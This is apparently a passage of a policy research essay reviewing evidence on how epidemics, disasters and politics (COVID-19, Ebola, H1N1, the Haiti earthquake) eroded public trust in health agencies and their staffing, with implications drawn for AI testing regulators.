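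The economists also had ratings of each government's strength at the time of an epidemic, based on its unity, its position in the legislature and its popular support. Among people who had lived through the worst epidemics, confidence in the national government fell 12.9 points more under governments in the weaker half than under those in the stronger half, where the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Leaders of stronger governments also lost approval, however, and the gap in approval between weak and strong governments was clear only when the economists narrowed the weak group to the bottom third.

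Their explanation is that weak governments respond badly. They had no international data on how governments had handled earlier epidemics, so they turned to COVID-19 and found that stronger governments had brought in measures sooner. The explanation is plausible, but they did not observe that a slow response to, say, cholera in 1991 reduced people's trust in the government of the day. They inferred this from how a different set of governments behaved thirty years later.

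The ratings also measure political strength, which is narrower than state capacity. A government with a large, united majority may still have few competent officials. The study is good evidence that political strength protects trust during an epidemic, but it leaves open whether a well-staffed civil service does the same. Eichengreen and colleagues describe a possible loop in which low trust lets an epidemic spread and the spread lowers trust further, which makes the next emergency harder to manage. This is the same mechanism as a disempowerment spiral, but they do not test for it.

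### Scientists and flu officials

AI oversight also depends on public trust in specialists. *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2020) applied the same method to a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. Living through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 did not change people's view of science as an activity, but it lowered their trust in scientists and in the benefits of scientists' work. People with little scientific education accounted for the decline. Lower trust was associated with more negative views of vaccines and lower rates of child vaccination, so the distrust affected later public-health efforts.

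The economists attribute the loss of trust in politicians to slow or ineffective policy, and the loss of trust in scientists to inconsistent communication during the epidemic. If a government acted quickly while its advisers contradicted each other, people might therefore keep their trust in politicians but lose trust in scientists. The loss of trust in scientists tended to be greater for those who worked for private companies than for those at universities. This could matter for AI, because companies employ many of the people best able to say whether a model is safe.

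*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) is a small study that followed the same people through the 2009 H1N1 (swine flu) pandemic. The researchers posted a questionnaire about bird flu to 2,400 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009, and the pandemic broke out while the replies were coming in. They wrote to the respondents again a year later, and 602 people answered both times. Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions on the list, most of all in the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. The exception was the governments of the affected countries.

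These data contain a faint sign of a rally in trust. People who returned the first questionnaire after the outbreak reported slightly more trust than people who returned it before the outbreak, and a year later that difference had vanished. The correlation is weak (about 0.1), and late responders may differ from early ones, so this evidence is tentative.

The Swiss respondents lost trust even though the pandemic turned out much milder than officials had feared. Much of the vaccine arrived after the main waves of infection. By 2010, 67 per cent of respondents thought the government had put too much pressure on people to get vaccinated, and 44 per cent believed it had exaggerated the crisis to use up its stocks of the flu drug Tamiflu. These people doubted officials' motives as well as their competence. The WHO and drug companies lost the most trust, perhaps because news reports early that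 year had alleged conflicts of interest between them.

The panel has no comparison group, so other events that year may have caused some of the fall in trust, and the sample may not represent the Swiss population. Even so, the fall suggests that false alarms can reduce trust. If an agency persuades a government to hold back an AI system and nothing bad happens, the agency could lose trust as the Swiss health authorities did. After a real catastrophe, people would be more likely to complain that officials had done too little.

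### Ebola

In parts of West Africa, trust in government seems to have risen after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, which killed more than 11,000 people, mainly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Flückiger, Ludwig and Onder (2019), in *Ebola and State Legitimacy*, found that trust in government authorities rose with a region's exposure to the disease. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the research, *How the Ebola crisis affected people’s trust in their governments* (2019), trust rose strongly in Guéckédou, the remote part of Guinea where the epidemic began.

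Trust rose because people saw the state do something useful. In text-message surveys, people in the worst-hit regions valued the control measures most. Trust rose especially where most people belonged to politically excluded ethnic groups, perhaps because the governments had to work with local leaders to stop the disease. The governing parties gained a disproportionate number of votes in the hard-hit regions at the next presidential elections. Where the response was ineffective, it undermined trust.

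The method compares regions, so it is poor at detecting a change that affected a whole country. If trust had fallen everywhere but less in the hard-hit regions, the comparison would still have favoured those regions. Work on Sierra Leone suggests that this is a real concern. Cannonier (2025) matched exposed people with similar unexposed people and estimated that trust in the government and other public bodies fell by between 11.6 and 33.6 per cent, mainly because people thought the government had handled the epidemic and its health services badly. *Beyond outbreak zones* (Lippe, 2026), an undergraduate thesis and so a weaker source, found no significant difference between more and less exposed chiefdoms, and argues that the damage was nationwide.

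Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, asked 1,433 Liberians in early 2018 how much they had trusted the government to protect their health at five stages of the epidemic. In Tubmanburg, the hardest hit of the three towns surveyed, trust fell significantly between the start and the peak. In that time the government quarantined West Point, a slum in the capital, and its forces fired into a protesting crowd and killed a teenage boy. Trust appeared to recover later, as cases fell. The details are uncertain, because respondents were recalling how they had felt two to four years earlier and already knew how the epidemic had ended. But a poll taken at the peak, after the shooting and the government's failures, would probably have found less trust than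 one taken a year after the response had succeeded in ending the epidemic.

People's earlier experience of the state mattered too. Wilkinson and Fairhead (2017), in *Comparing social resistance to Ebola response between Sierra Leone and Guinea*, ask why defiant resistance to Ebola teams was rarer in Sierra Leone than in Guinea. They reject the popular explanation, culture, and point to people's past experience of the state and how well the response fitted with institutions they already trusted. Yet in Guéckédou, in Guinea, trust rose sharply, so a state that starts badly with the public can evidently still regain trust if it then responds well.

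### Floods, hurricanes and earthquakes

People don't expect a government to prevent an earthquake, so they judge it on preparation and relief. Much of the evidence here concerns votes rather than trust. When the Elbe flooded in August 2002, weeks before an election, the German government sent soldiers and money. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) estimates that this response won the governing Social Democrats about 7 extra percentage points in the flooded areas. A quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009. Compared with the epidemic scar, which lasted two decades, this suggests that people remember failure for longer than they remember help, although votes are only a rough guide to trust.

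Chile was a fairly strong state when an earthquake and tsunami struck it in 2010. Ryan Carlin, Gregory Love and Elizabeth Zechmeister reported in *Natural Disaster and Democratic Legitimacy* (2014) that Chileans who had suffered damage thought less of their municipal government and gave weaker support to democratic values. Even a strong state may still lose the trust of the people who lose the most in a disaster.

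Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. This is a problem for AI oversight, because nearly everything a testing agency does is preparation. A government could keep its popularity after a disaster by handing out money quickly, and conclude that funding testers wins it no votes.

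### Who would get the blame after an AI disaster

In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank seven officials by their responsibility for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and varied what they told people about each one. Respondents who saw the officials' party tended to blame those from the other side. Those who also learned what each official's job was made more principled judgments. Few voters could say what the American government's AI testing centre is responsible for, so after an AI-made epidemic many would probably assign blame by party.

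The epidemic studies suggest that people blame the institutions they think were in charge. They lost confidence in the health system but not in the banks or the army. An earthquake or a natural epidemic might therefore leave an AI testing agency's reputation intact, even if it ruined the health ministry's. An attack with an AI system would raise doubts about the agency itself, especially if it had tested the model beforehand and had not warned of the danger. If testing was voluntary, the agency might have seen the danger but lacked the power to stop the release, and it would have to explain this to people who had lost relatives.

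No study has measured how a disaster affects trust in a small technical regulator, because pollsters rarely ask about such bodies. The closest comparison is the health authorities, but most people had met a doctor or nurse before the epidemic and could weigh the failure against that experience. Most people would first hear of the AI agency in news about the attack.

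## What happened to trust in scientists and health agencies after COVID-19?

COVID-19 killed far more people than any of the 47 epidemics in the study by Eichengreen and colleagues. American pollsters have asked about the main agency involved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), since 2003, so their figures cover the years before the pandemic, the pandemic itself and a long period afterwards. The CDC is the national public health agency, which tracks outbreaks and advises doctors, schools and the public. Like CAISI, it employs specialists who measure a danger and warn about it, and it relies mostly on others to act on the warning.

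### Two falls, five years apart

Gallup asks Americans whether the CDC is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. The share answering "excellent" or "good" fell from 64 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in 2021, according to *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). It stayed at 40 or 41 per cent until 2024, then dropped to 31 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in September 2026, when a record 44 per cent rated the agency's work poor. Gallup asked only about 600 people in 2026, so chance could explain part of the latest five-point drop, but not the 38-point fall since 2019.

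The CDC lost 24 of those 38 points between 2019 and 2021, mostly because positive ratings among Republicans and independents who lean towards them fell from 70 to 16 per cent. The steady 40 per cent from 2021 to 2024 was an average of high ratings from Democrats and low ratings from Republicans. Ratings among Democrats and their leaners then fell from 65 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026, while Republicans' ratings rose from 19 to 32 per cent. An agency that only one party supports can still expect that party to defend an unpopular decision, but by 2026 the CDC could not expect that from either party.

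### How much trust fell depends on the question

Other pollsters ask different questions and get declines of very different sizes. The Pew Research Center asks how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report that 87 per cent had at least a fair amount in April 2020, 73 per cent in October 2023 and 77 per cent in October 2025. The share was already 86 per cent in January 2019, so the 2020 figure was not a brief peak. Among Republicans, the share fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has stayed near its December 2021 level, at 65 per cent in 2025.

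In September 2025, Gallup found that only 34 per cent of Democrats rated the CDC's work positively. A month later, 90 per cent of Democrats had confidence in scientists. They had turned against the people running the agency, or what it was now doing, but their opinion of scientists had not changed.

*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of Americans who trust the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77 per cent in spring 2025 to 50 per cent a year later. Trust fell from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67. Earlier polls in the series, going back to February 2022, had put overall trust between 74 and 78 per cent. In 2023, more than three quarters of Americans trusted the CDC's advice, but only 41 per cent told Gallup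 it was doing a good job.

These results are compatible. Someone who thinks the CDC did an "only fair" job in the pandemic may still follow its advice on measles. The two polls also count lukewarm answers differently. Gallup counts "only fair" against the agency, while the Harvard poll counts people who trust the CDC "somewhat" as trusting it.

Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) collected 582,634 responses over 24 survey rounds for *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They found that the share of respondents who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. In the two rounds from spring and summer 2023, 42 per cent chose "a lot", 47 per cent chose "some" and 11 per cent chose "a little" or "not at all". Most of the people who stopped choosing "a lot" probably moved to "some".

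Several features of this survey may exaggerate the fall in trust. It began in April 2020, when doctors' standing was unusually high. Perlis and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who rated physicians' ethics highly rose from 65 per cent in 2019 to 77 per cent in 2020. The question also changed. Until August 2022 they asked whether doctors would do the right thing about the coronavirus outbreak, and after that whether doctors would "do what is right" in general. When they asked about 4,000 people both versions, the answers correlated strongly (0.76), but the averages could still differ. The respondents were also volunteers from online panels, weighted to resemble the population. The large sample reduces chance error, but it can't correct for any differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

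Poll results on trust depend on the sample and wording. According to The Hill's *Polls show trust in scientific, political institutions eroding*, a university consortium found in September 2020 that nearly 8 in 10 Americans trusted the CDC, down from 87 per cent in April. KFF (2020), a health policy research organisation, found a drop of 16 points, to 67 per cent, over the same months. KFF has since changed its question from information about the coronavirus to information about vaccines and then about health in general, so its trend mixes changes in opinion with changes in wording.

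Wording even affects which party now trusts the CDC more. When KFF (2026) asked in July about "reliable health information", 58 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans trusted the agency. But Republicans trust it more in the other two polls, by 12 points in Gallup's and by 33 in Harvard's.

*Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and Malik, 2025) reports the results of four small online surveys that used the same question. The share of respondents with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82 per cent in February 2020 to 68 per cent that May and 56 per cent in 2022, then rose to 60 per cent in 2024. Confidence in people's own doctors fell by only 6 per cent over the four years, and confidence in local health departments rose.

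| Survey | Answers that count as trust | Before or early in the pandemic | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Adkins | The CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 64% (2019) | 40% (2024), 26% (2026) |
| KFF | A great deal or a fair amount of trust in the CDC's information | 83% (April 2020) | 67% (September 2020), 51% (July 2026) |
| Melchinger and colleagues | 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence in the CDC | 82% (February 2020) | 60% (2024) |
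| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | Trust in CDC advice, a great deal or somewhat | Series starts in 2022 | 77% (2025), 50% (2026) |
| Kennedy and Kikuchi | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 87% (April 2020) | 73% (2023), 77% (2025) |
| Perlis and colleagues | A lot of trust in physicians and hospitals | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) |

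Strong trust shrank much more than trust of any kind. After adjusting for age, income, education and similar differences, Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of having had a COVID-19 vaccine were 2.5 times as high among people with some trust in physicians and hospitals as among people with none, and 4.9 times as high among people with a lot. People with some trust therefore had roughly half the odds of those with a lot. Trust may not be the whole cause, since a good experience of vaccination could also raise trust. Still, when strong trust in an agency weakens, fewer people will probably follow its decisions, even if polls show that most still trust it.

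### The Ebola dip that went away

The CDC had lost public confidence once before COVID-19. In autumn 2014, doctors in Dallas treated the first Ebola patient diagnosed in the United States, and two of the nurses caught the disease. *Public confidence in CDC nosedives, poll finds*, by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, reported that 37 per cent of people rated the agency positively in a CBS News poll that October. Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of CDC Down After Ebola Crisis* (2014) reported 50 per cent in November, down from 60 per cent in 2013. The rating fell from 65 to 40 per cent among Republicans and from 71 to 63 per cent among Democrats. Ratings of the other eight agencies that Gallup asked about in both years did not fall, so people were reacting to the CDC's crisis rather than to government in general.

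By 2017 the CDC's rating was back at 66 per cent. Donald Trump's presidency may have improved Republicans' views of federal agencies by then, but much of the recovery probably came earlier. East Idaho News' *Seven in 10 Have a Favorable View of the CDC* reports that 70 per cent viewed the agency favourably in a Pew poll soon after the scare, though it is easier to view an agency favourably than to say it does a good job. The IRS, the tax authority, had recovered at a similar speed. Its rating fell to 27 per cent in May 2013, after officials were accused of targeting Republican-aligned groups, and was back at 41 per cent eighteen months later.

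Gallup suggested in 2014 that the CDC would recover once the controversy over Ebola subsided, but the controversy over COVID-19 did not subside. Four people were diagnosed with Ebola in the United States that year, and hardly anyone had to change how they lived. COVID-19 had killed more than 180,000 Americans by September 2020, and advice on masks, schools and vaccines continued for years and sometimes changed. Politicians also prolonged the controversy. *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* recounts that Trump criticised the agency's guidance on reopening schools and called its director "confused" about vaccines. In June 2023, after the official emergency had expired, House Republicans accused the next director of misrepresenting how well the vaccines worked.

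The pandemic's length and severity cannot fully explain the loss of trust, because Democrats lived through the same disease, heard the same advice, and came to think better of the CDC. Between 2019 and 2021, favourable ratings of the CDC in Gallup's polls rose from 61 to 72 per cent among Democrats and fell from 71 to 14 per cent among Republicans, counting only people who identify with a party. An AI-made epidemic would resemble COVID-19 more than the Ebola scare, and it would also leave wealthy companies with a direct interest in prolonging the argument about what regulators had done.

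### The pandemic or the president?

Americans tend to think better of federal agencies when their own party runs them, and Joe Biden replaced Trump between Gallup's 2019 and 2021 polls. Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) can be used to estimate how much of the fall in the CDC's rating came from that change. Republicans' ratings fell by 25 points on average across the 13 agencies rated in both years, but their rating of the CDC fell by 57. About 32 points of that drop therefore need an explanation other than a new president and a generally bad mood. Independents had not just seen their party lose the White House, but their rating of the CDC still fell by 28 points, twice their average drop of 14.

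KFF found that the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC's information about the virus dropped from 90 to 60 per cent between April and September 2020, when Trump was still president and his own appointee ran the agency. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* followed the same people through the first year of the pandemic and found that those who had voted for Trump lost trust in the federal government and in Trump, but kept it in their local governments. The decline in trust therefore began with the pandemic and the political fight over it, and the election then made it worse.

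The fall in trust that started in 2025 did not follow an epidemic the size of COVID-19. Robert F. Kennedy Jr became health secretary that February, and the government fired the CDC's director in August. In January 2026 the CDC cut the routine childhood vaccine schedule to 11 diseases, down from 17 before changes began the previous October. Kennedy predicted that this would "rebuild trust in public health". Among the half of adults who had heard about the change, KFF found that 53 per cent trusted federal health agencies less because of it and 14 per cent trusted them more. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) describes a survey series in which the loss of confidence in the CDC, the medicines regulator and the main medical research agency also dates to 2025.

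Much of the change in trust has little to do with health. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share among Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that the job rating of FEMA, the disaster-relief agency, fell 20 points in a year, more than twice the CDC's drop. Gallup notes that partisans' ratings shifted in the same way after earlier changes of president.

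Comparing 2019 with 2026 largely removes this partisan swing, because Trump was president in both years. In 2019, 70 per cent of Republicans and their leaners rated the CDC positively. In 2026, after well over a year under a health secretary whom Trump had chosen, 32 per cent did. The health secretary's criticism of the agency may account for some of the drop, since it has given Republicans reasons to keep thinking badly of the CDC's past. Even so, this is the best sign that the pandemic did lasting damage. The rating was still 38 points below its 2019 level more than six years after the outbreak, and the hypothetical decision about an AI release came in the fifth year.

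Licensing bodies seem vulnerable to a loss of trust as well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans may buy, which makes it a closer model for an AI licensing agency than the CDC. Its overall rating fell only from 44 to 40 per cent between 2019 and 2021, but its rating among Democrats rose by 25 points, so its rating among other people must have fallen sharply. By 2026 its overall rating was 25 per cent, the lowest on record.

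### Did the first fall make the second possible?

The fall in Republicans' trust in the CDC may have led to the later fall in Democrats' trust. Once most Republicans had stopped trusting the agency, a Republican president could appoint one of its critics, change its advice and remove its director without losing much support among his own voters. Democrats then lost trust in the agency because of those acts. If this is what happened, the pandemic damaged the agency twice, first by lowering public trust and then by giving politicians an opening to damage it further. An AI regulator could be damaged in the same way some years after a disaster, by a government that had wanted to abolish it for other reasons.

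According to Pearson's (2026) Nature feature, *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science*, a 2025 Trump executive order cited the fall in public confidence in scientists over the previous five years as a reason for new controls on research. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that the administration was treating science as untrustworthy to justify destroying parts of it. Confidence in scientists had fallen by about ten points on Pew's measure, and nearly all of the fall was among people on the president's side of politics.

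But a politician's stated reason for a decision may not be its cause. The administration also moved money away from climate research, which had nothing to do with the pandemic. FEMA's rating fell only three points between 2019 and 2021 but had the steepest drop of 2025, so an agency could lose trust later without having lost much during the pandemic. The party divide over science is also older than COVID-19. Using survey data, Druckman and others date it to about 2005–10 and attribute it partly to religious voters moving to the Republicans and graduates to the Democrats. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat told Pearson that some politicians had begun using resentment of universities in the mid-1990s. A president hostile to the health agencies might have taken office even without the pandemic.

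Following the same people over time would give better evidence. If the pandemic made the changes of 2025 possible, Republicans who lost confidence in the CDC in 2020 and 2021 should turn out to have supported those changes more than Republicans with similar views who kept their confidence. Gallup, KFF and Pew mostly publish surveys that question different people each time, which cannot show this. Comparing American states would also help. Legislatures in states where trust fell most would be expected to have limited their health departments more than legislatures controlled by the same party in other states. It would also help to know whether the senators who voted to confirm the health secretary would have rejected him in 2019, though their stated reasons may not settle this.

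Until someone does this work, the hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The weaker claim, that the pandemic gave the administration a justification it would otherwise have lacked, is already well supported. Druckman expects support for science to rise and fall as administrations change, with one building up institutions and the next tearing them down. The American bodies that test AI already depend on the president's support, so an AI agency that both parties associated with one side could be built up and torn down in the same way.

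### Other countries

The pandemic's effect on trust in the United States is a poor guide to its effect elsewhere. In June 2021, a few months after the first vaccines arrived, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (*Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, 2023) asked 2,035 British adults how their trust in scientists had changed since the start of the pandemic. They found that 33 per cent said they trusted scientists more, 7 per cent said they trusted them less and 60 per cent reported no change.

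People often misremember their earlier opinions, so the researchers also asked about geologists, who had played no part in the pandemic. Ninety per cent reported no change in their trust in geologists, which suggests that the gain for scientists reflected more than general goodwill. The researchers also asked half of the sample about drug companies "such as Pfizer" and the other half about GlaxoSmithKline, which had no prominent vaccine at the time, and found that the gains were associated with the vaccine effort. People who had distrusted science before the pandemic were more likely to say that they now trusted it even less. Political attitude did not predict whose trust had changed, unlike in the American figures.

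*Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) reports on five surveys conducted in Finland between April 2020 and March 2022. Over that period, more and more people thought the public health institute was handling the crisis well and trusted official information about vaccines. Confidence in the health ministry dipped early and then recovered, and only trust in university experts on COVID-19 declined.

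These gains in trust came even though the institute and the ministry disagreed openly in late 2021 about how strict the restrictions should be. Over the two years, fewer Finns gave disagreement among experts as a reason to distrust science. This fits poorly with Eichengreen and colleagues' explanation for earlier epidemics, that inconsistent messages reduced public trust in scientists. Finland had a populist party whose supporters were more sceptical, but no major party opposed vaccination, and opposition leaders held back their criticism at first. The surveys over-represent graduates, and they end in March 2022, so they don't show whether the gains lasted.

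Results from several other countries also differ from the American ones. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found lower trust in American government, but cites a survey of more than 10,000 Swedes whose trust in institutions rose. Perlis and colleagues cite a large Chinese study in which trust in doctors increased markedly, and say the fall they measured may be specific to the United States.

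Pearson found little sign of a worldwide collapse in trust in scientists. In a 2022–23 survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, scientists received an average trust score of 3.6 out of 5, with the United States in the top third. This was a single survey, though, so the average could be lower than it was in 2019.

Pearson's review also reports declines outside America. In Britain, the share of people with "a lot" of trust in science fell from 63 per cent in 2020 to 34 per cent in a survey published in April 2026, although 84 per cent still had at least some. As with American doctors, strong trust had turned into moderate trust. The gains of June 2021 may have been partly a response to the arrival of the vaccines. People's belief that childhood vaccines are important fell in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic. People can evidently keep trusting scientists as a group while growing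 more doubtful about a particular thing scientists recommend.

The United States stands out for how far its two parties moved in opposite directions on trust in scientists. People on the right also trust scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain, while in Indonesia and Malaysia lower trust is associated with the left or with neither side. Finland's experience suggests that a disease need not split a country's trust if its main parties do not take opposite sides on the response. Most leading AI companies are American, so the regulator whose refusal would matter most after a catastrophe would probably be in the country where this split has been widest.

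## Do catastrophes cost the state its skilled staff and legal powers?

An agency can keep working while the public thinks badly of it, but it needs staff who understand an AI model to judge it and legal power to hold it back. Disasters can kill skilled government staff, make them want to leave, and give politicians a reason or an opportunity to dismiss them. Legislatures can also withdraw the powers that officials used in the emergency. Most of the evidence concerns health departments, because epidemics strain them most and researchers have tried to count their staff.

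### Deaths

Liberia had about 50 doctors when Ebola arrived in 2014, and the disease killed about five of them. Health workers caught it from their patients. They were 21 to 32 times as likely as other people to become infected, according to the World Bank's *The Ebola epidemic may be over soon but the emergency won't be*. The World Bank's *Disproportionate deaths among health care workers from Ebola* (2015) compares health workers' deaths up to May 2015 with deaths in the whole population.

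| Country | Share of the population that died of Ebola | Share of doctors, nurses and midwives that died of Ebola | Projected rise in deaths of mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 0.11% | 8.07% | 111% |
| Sierra Leone | 0.06% | 6.85% | 74% |
| Guinea | 0.02% | 1.45% | 38% |

The last column is a projection of how deaths among mothers would change after the epidemic because there were fewer staff to attend births. The economists combined the number of health workers lost with an estimate, drawn from many countries, of how mothers' death rates vary with the supply of health workers. They warn that this relationship may differ in these three countries. It seems implausible that losing 8 per cent of its health workers would more than double the number of mothers who die in Liberia, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

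Most of the shortage of health workers in these three countries predated Ebola. According to the same study, they needed to hire 240 doctors, nurses and midwives at once to prevent the extra deaths, and 43,565 to give everyone adequate access to basic care. Mercy Corps' *Ebola's effect on healthcare systems in Africa* reports that 513 of the 881 doctors, nurses and midwives who caught the disease in West Africa died, a small number compared with the shortage.

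The earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010 hit the government directly. It struck just before five in the afternoon, and about 75 per cent of public employees worked in the Port-au-Prince area, according to the Government of Haiti's damage assessment, *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010). Human Rights Watch reports that the earthquake damaged or destroyed 28 of the 29 ministry buildings.

Estimates of how many Haitian officials died in the earthquake vary widely. The OECD's *Strategic management of the public service in Haiti* cites a United Nations figure of more than 16,000 officials lost. Human Rights Watch gives 20 to 40 per cent of the civil service, based on estimates from charities, news outlets and the World Bank, and a U.S. government fact sheet says up to 30 per cent died. A 2014 census found 70,594 public employees, according to HaitiLibre's *The Haitian Public Service in figures* (2015).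 If there were about 80,000 before the earthquake, 16,000 was a fifth of them. A loss of 30 to 40 per cent would mean 24,000 to 32,000 deaths, or more than a tenth of everyone the earthquake killed, in a group that made up less than 1 per cent of the population. The figure of 16,000 is more plausible, and even that may include people who survived but moved away.

The earthquake also destroyed files and computer data in several key ministries, and most of the justice system's archives in the capital. The number of permanent officials recovered to nearly 82,000 by the end of 2017, according to the OECD's main figure, although a more recent estimate the OECD received was closer to 71,000. Changes in skill are harder to trace. The official assessment attributed poor public services before 2010 to a lack of technical skills, so the later weakness of the Haitian state cannot all be due to the earthquake.

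AI testers do not treat patients, so an epidemic would probably not kill them at the rate Ebola killed nurses. Haiti's experience is more relevant, because a testing body may keep most of its people and records in one or two offices.

### Departures

Far more health officials leave their jobs than die in them. *The Exodus Of State And Local Public Health Employees*, by Leider, Castrucci and colleagues, compared the plans American public health staff reported in 2017 with their actual departures by 2021. According to a summary of the results, *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left* (McDill, 2023), 46 per cent of about 150,000 employees had left their organisations, including 74 per cent of those aged 35 or younger and 77 per cent of those with five years' service or less. If the trend continued, as many as 129,000 workers, or 57 per cent of the workforce, could leave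 by 2025.

Much of this was probably ordinary turnover. Leider and colleagues' own subtitle states that separations "started before and continued throughout COVID-19", and more than half of the period they studied came before the pandemic. If people left at a steady rate, the yearly loss was

$$1 - (1 - 0.46)^{1/4} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 per cent. McDill describes the exodus as "accelerated by the pandemic", but a comparison of 2017 with 2021 cannot show whether people began to leave faster in 2020.

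Hare Bork, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts*, found that 44 per cent of state and local public health workers surveyed in the pandemic's second winter were considering leaving or retiring within five years. Of these, 76 per cent had begun to think about it since the pandemic started. But the share who intended to leave was comparable with earlier surveys, and people who are thinking of changing jobs have often been doing so for only a year or two, so in almost any year most of them would say they had started recently. The survey also missed workers who had already left, so actual turnover may have been higher than these intentions suggest.

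The workforce grew even as people were leaving. *Enumeration 2024* (Leider, Balio and colleagues, 2025) estimates that state and local agencies employed about 206,500 people in 2019 and 239,000 in 2022, an increase of nearly 16 per cent. No government body counts these workers, so the researchers combined several surveys and filled the gaps statistically. They attribute the growth to emergency federal money, and many of the added staff were temporary or part-time. One of the two main funds has expired and the other ends in 2027. It is uncertain how the total changed after 2022.

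An agency that loses 14 per cent of its staff every year and replaces them all keeps a stable headcount, but about 54 per cent of its staff will always have five years' service or less. The de Beaumont Foundation's *Public health workers are younger, committed, and burned out* (2025) reports the same share from its 2024 survey, when 75 per cent of staff intended to stay for the next year. Such an agency lacks people who remember the last emergency. Hare Bork and colleagues point out that COVID-19 may have been the first public health emergency for many of these workers, and that if they left, little knowledge of it would remain for the next one. The newcomers had better formal qualifications, though. ASPPH's *Early-Career Workforce Trends* reports that the share of staff with a public health degree rose from 14 to 22 per cent between the 2021 and 2024 surveys.

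The 2008 financial crisis did more lasting damage to public health staffing than the pandemic did. Leider, Yeager and colleagues (2023), in *The State of the US Public Health Workforce*, report that the workforce lost at least 40,000 jobs between 2010 and 2013, when a fifth of it resigned, retired or was laid off. Public employment in general recovered from the recession, but public health largely did not until the pandemic brought in emergency money. By 2022, about fourteen years after the crisis, the headcount had only returned to its 2008 level, while the population had grown and many of the new staff were temporary. They describe a cycle of "neglect, panic, repeat", in which an emergency brings attention and money and both then fade. A disaster therefore adds staff at first, and the losses come later, when the money runs out.

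Route Fifty's *Amid Pandemic Recovery, Local Health Departments Grapple With Historic Turnover* (2021) reported that nearly 250 public health leaders had left their jobs since April 2020, the largest exodus on record. The pandemic had made public figures of people in very small posts. The health officer in Wilson County, Kansas, was a family doctor who had been paid $600 a month, mostly to oversee medical protocols and report to the county board every quarter.

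Harassment may have driven some of these people out, but the 2017–2021 study cannot show how many, because comparing people's plans with their departures does not show why they left. Hare Bork and colleagues found signs of strain when they asked staff what they needed, besides money, to respond to the pandemic. Thirty per cent chose more community support and 26 per cent chose more support from elected leaders, though neither answer measures threats or abuse.

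In DeKalb County, Georgia, the pandemic raised the price of the skills the health department most needed. Officials told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a registered nurse started there at $56,000, well below hospital pay and less than half of what some nurses could earn through temporary agencies during COVID-19 surges. Kathleen Toomey, the head of the state health department, believed that a later $5,000 raise for state employees had helped to slow and reverse staff losses.

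A catastrophe can also pull staff away from their normal work even if they keep their jobs. Hare Bork and colleagues found that 72 per cent of public health staff worked on the COVID-19 response at some point before January 2022. They could not determine how this affected work on smoking, alcohol or violence. A catastrophe could similarly divert the biologists who test AI models, and a staff list would not show it.

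### Dismissals

In March 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the US health department announced that it would shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 full-time staff, through about 10,000 layoffs and a similar number of resignations, early retirements and other departures. It said it was cutting staff to save $1.8 billion a year, merge overlapping offices and concentrate on chronic disease.

These reasons don't include mistakes made during the pandemic, and the same administration cut staff in departments that had no role in the pandemic response. The layoffs are therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe leads governments to dismiss experts. They better show what a government can do to an agency that has lost much of the public's trust, whether or not the catastrophe caused the loss.

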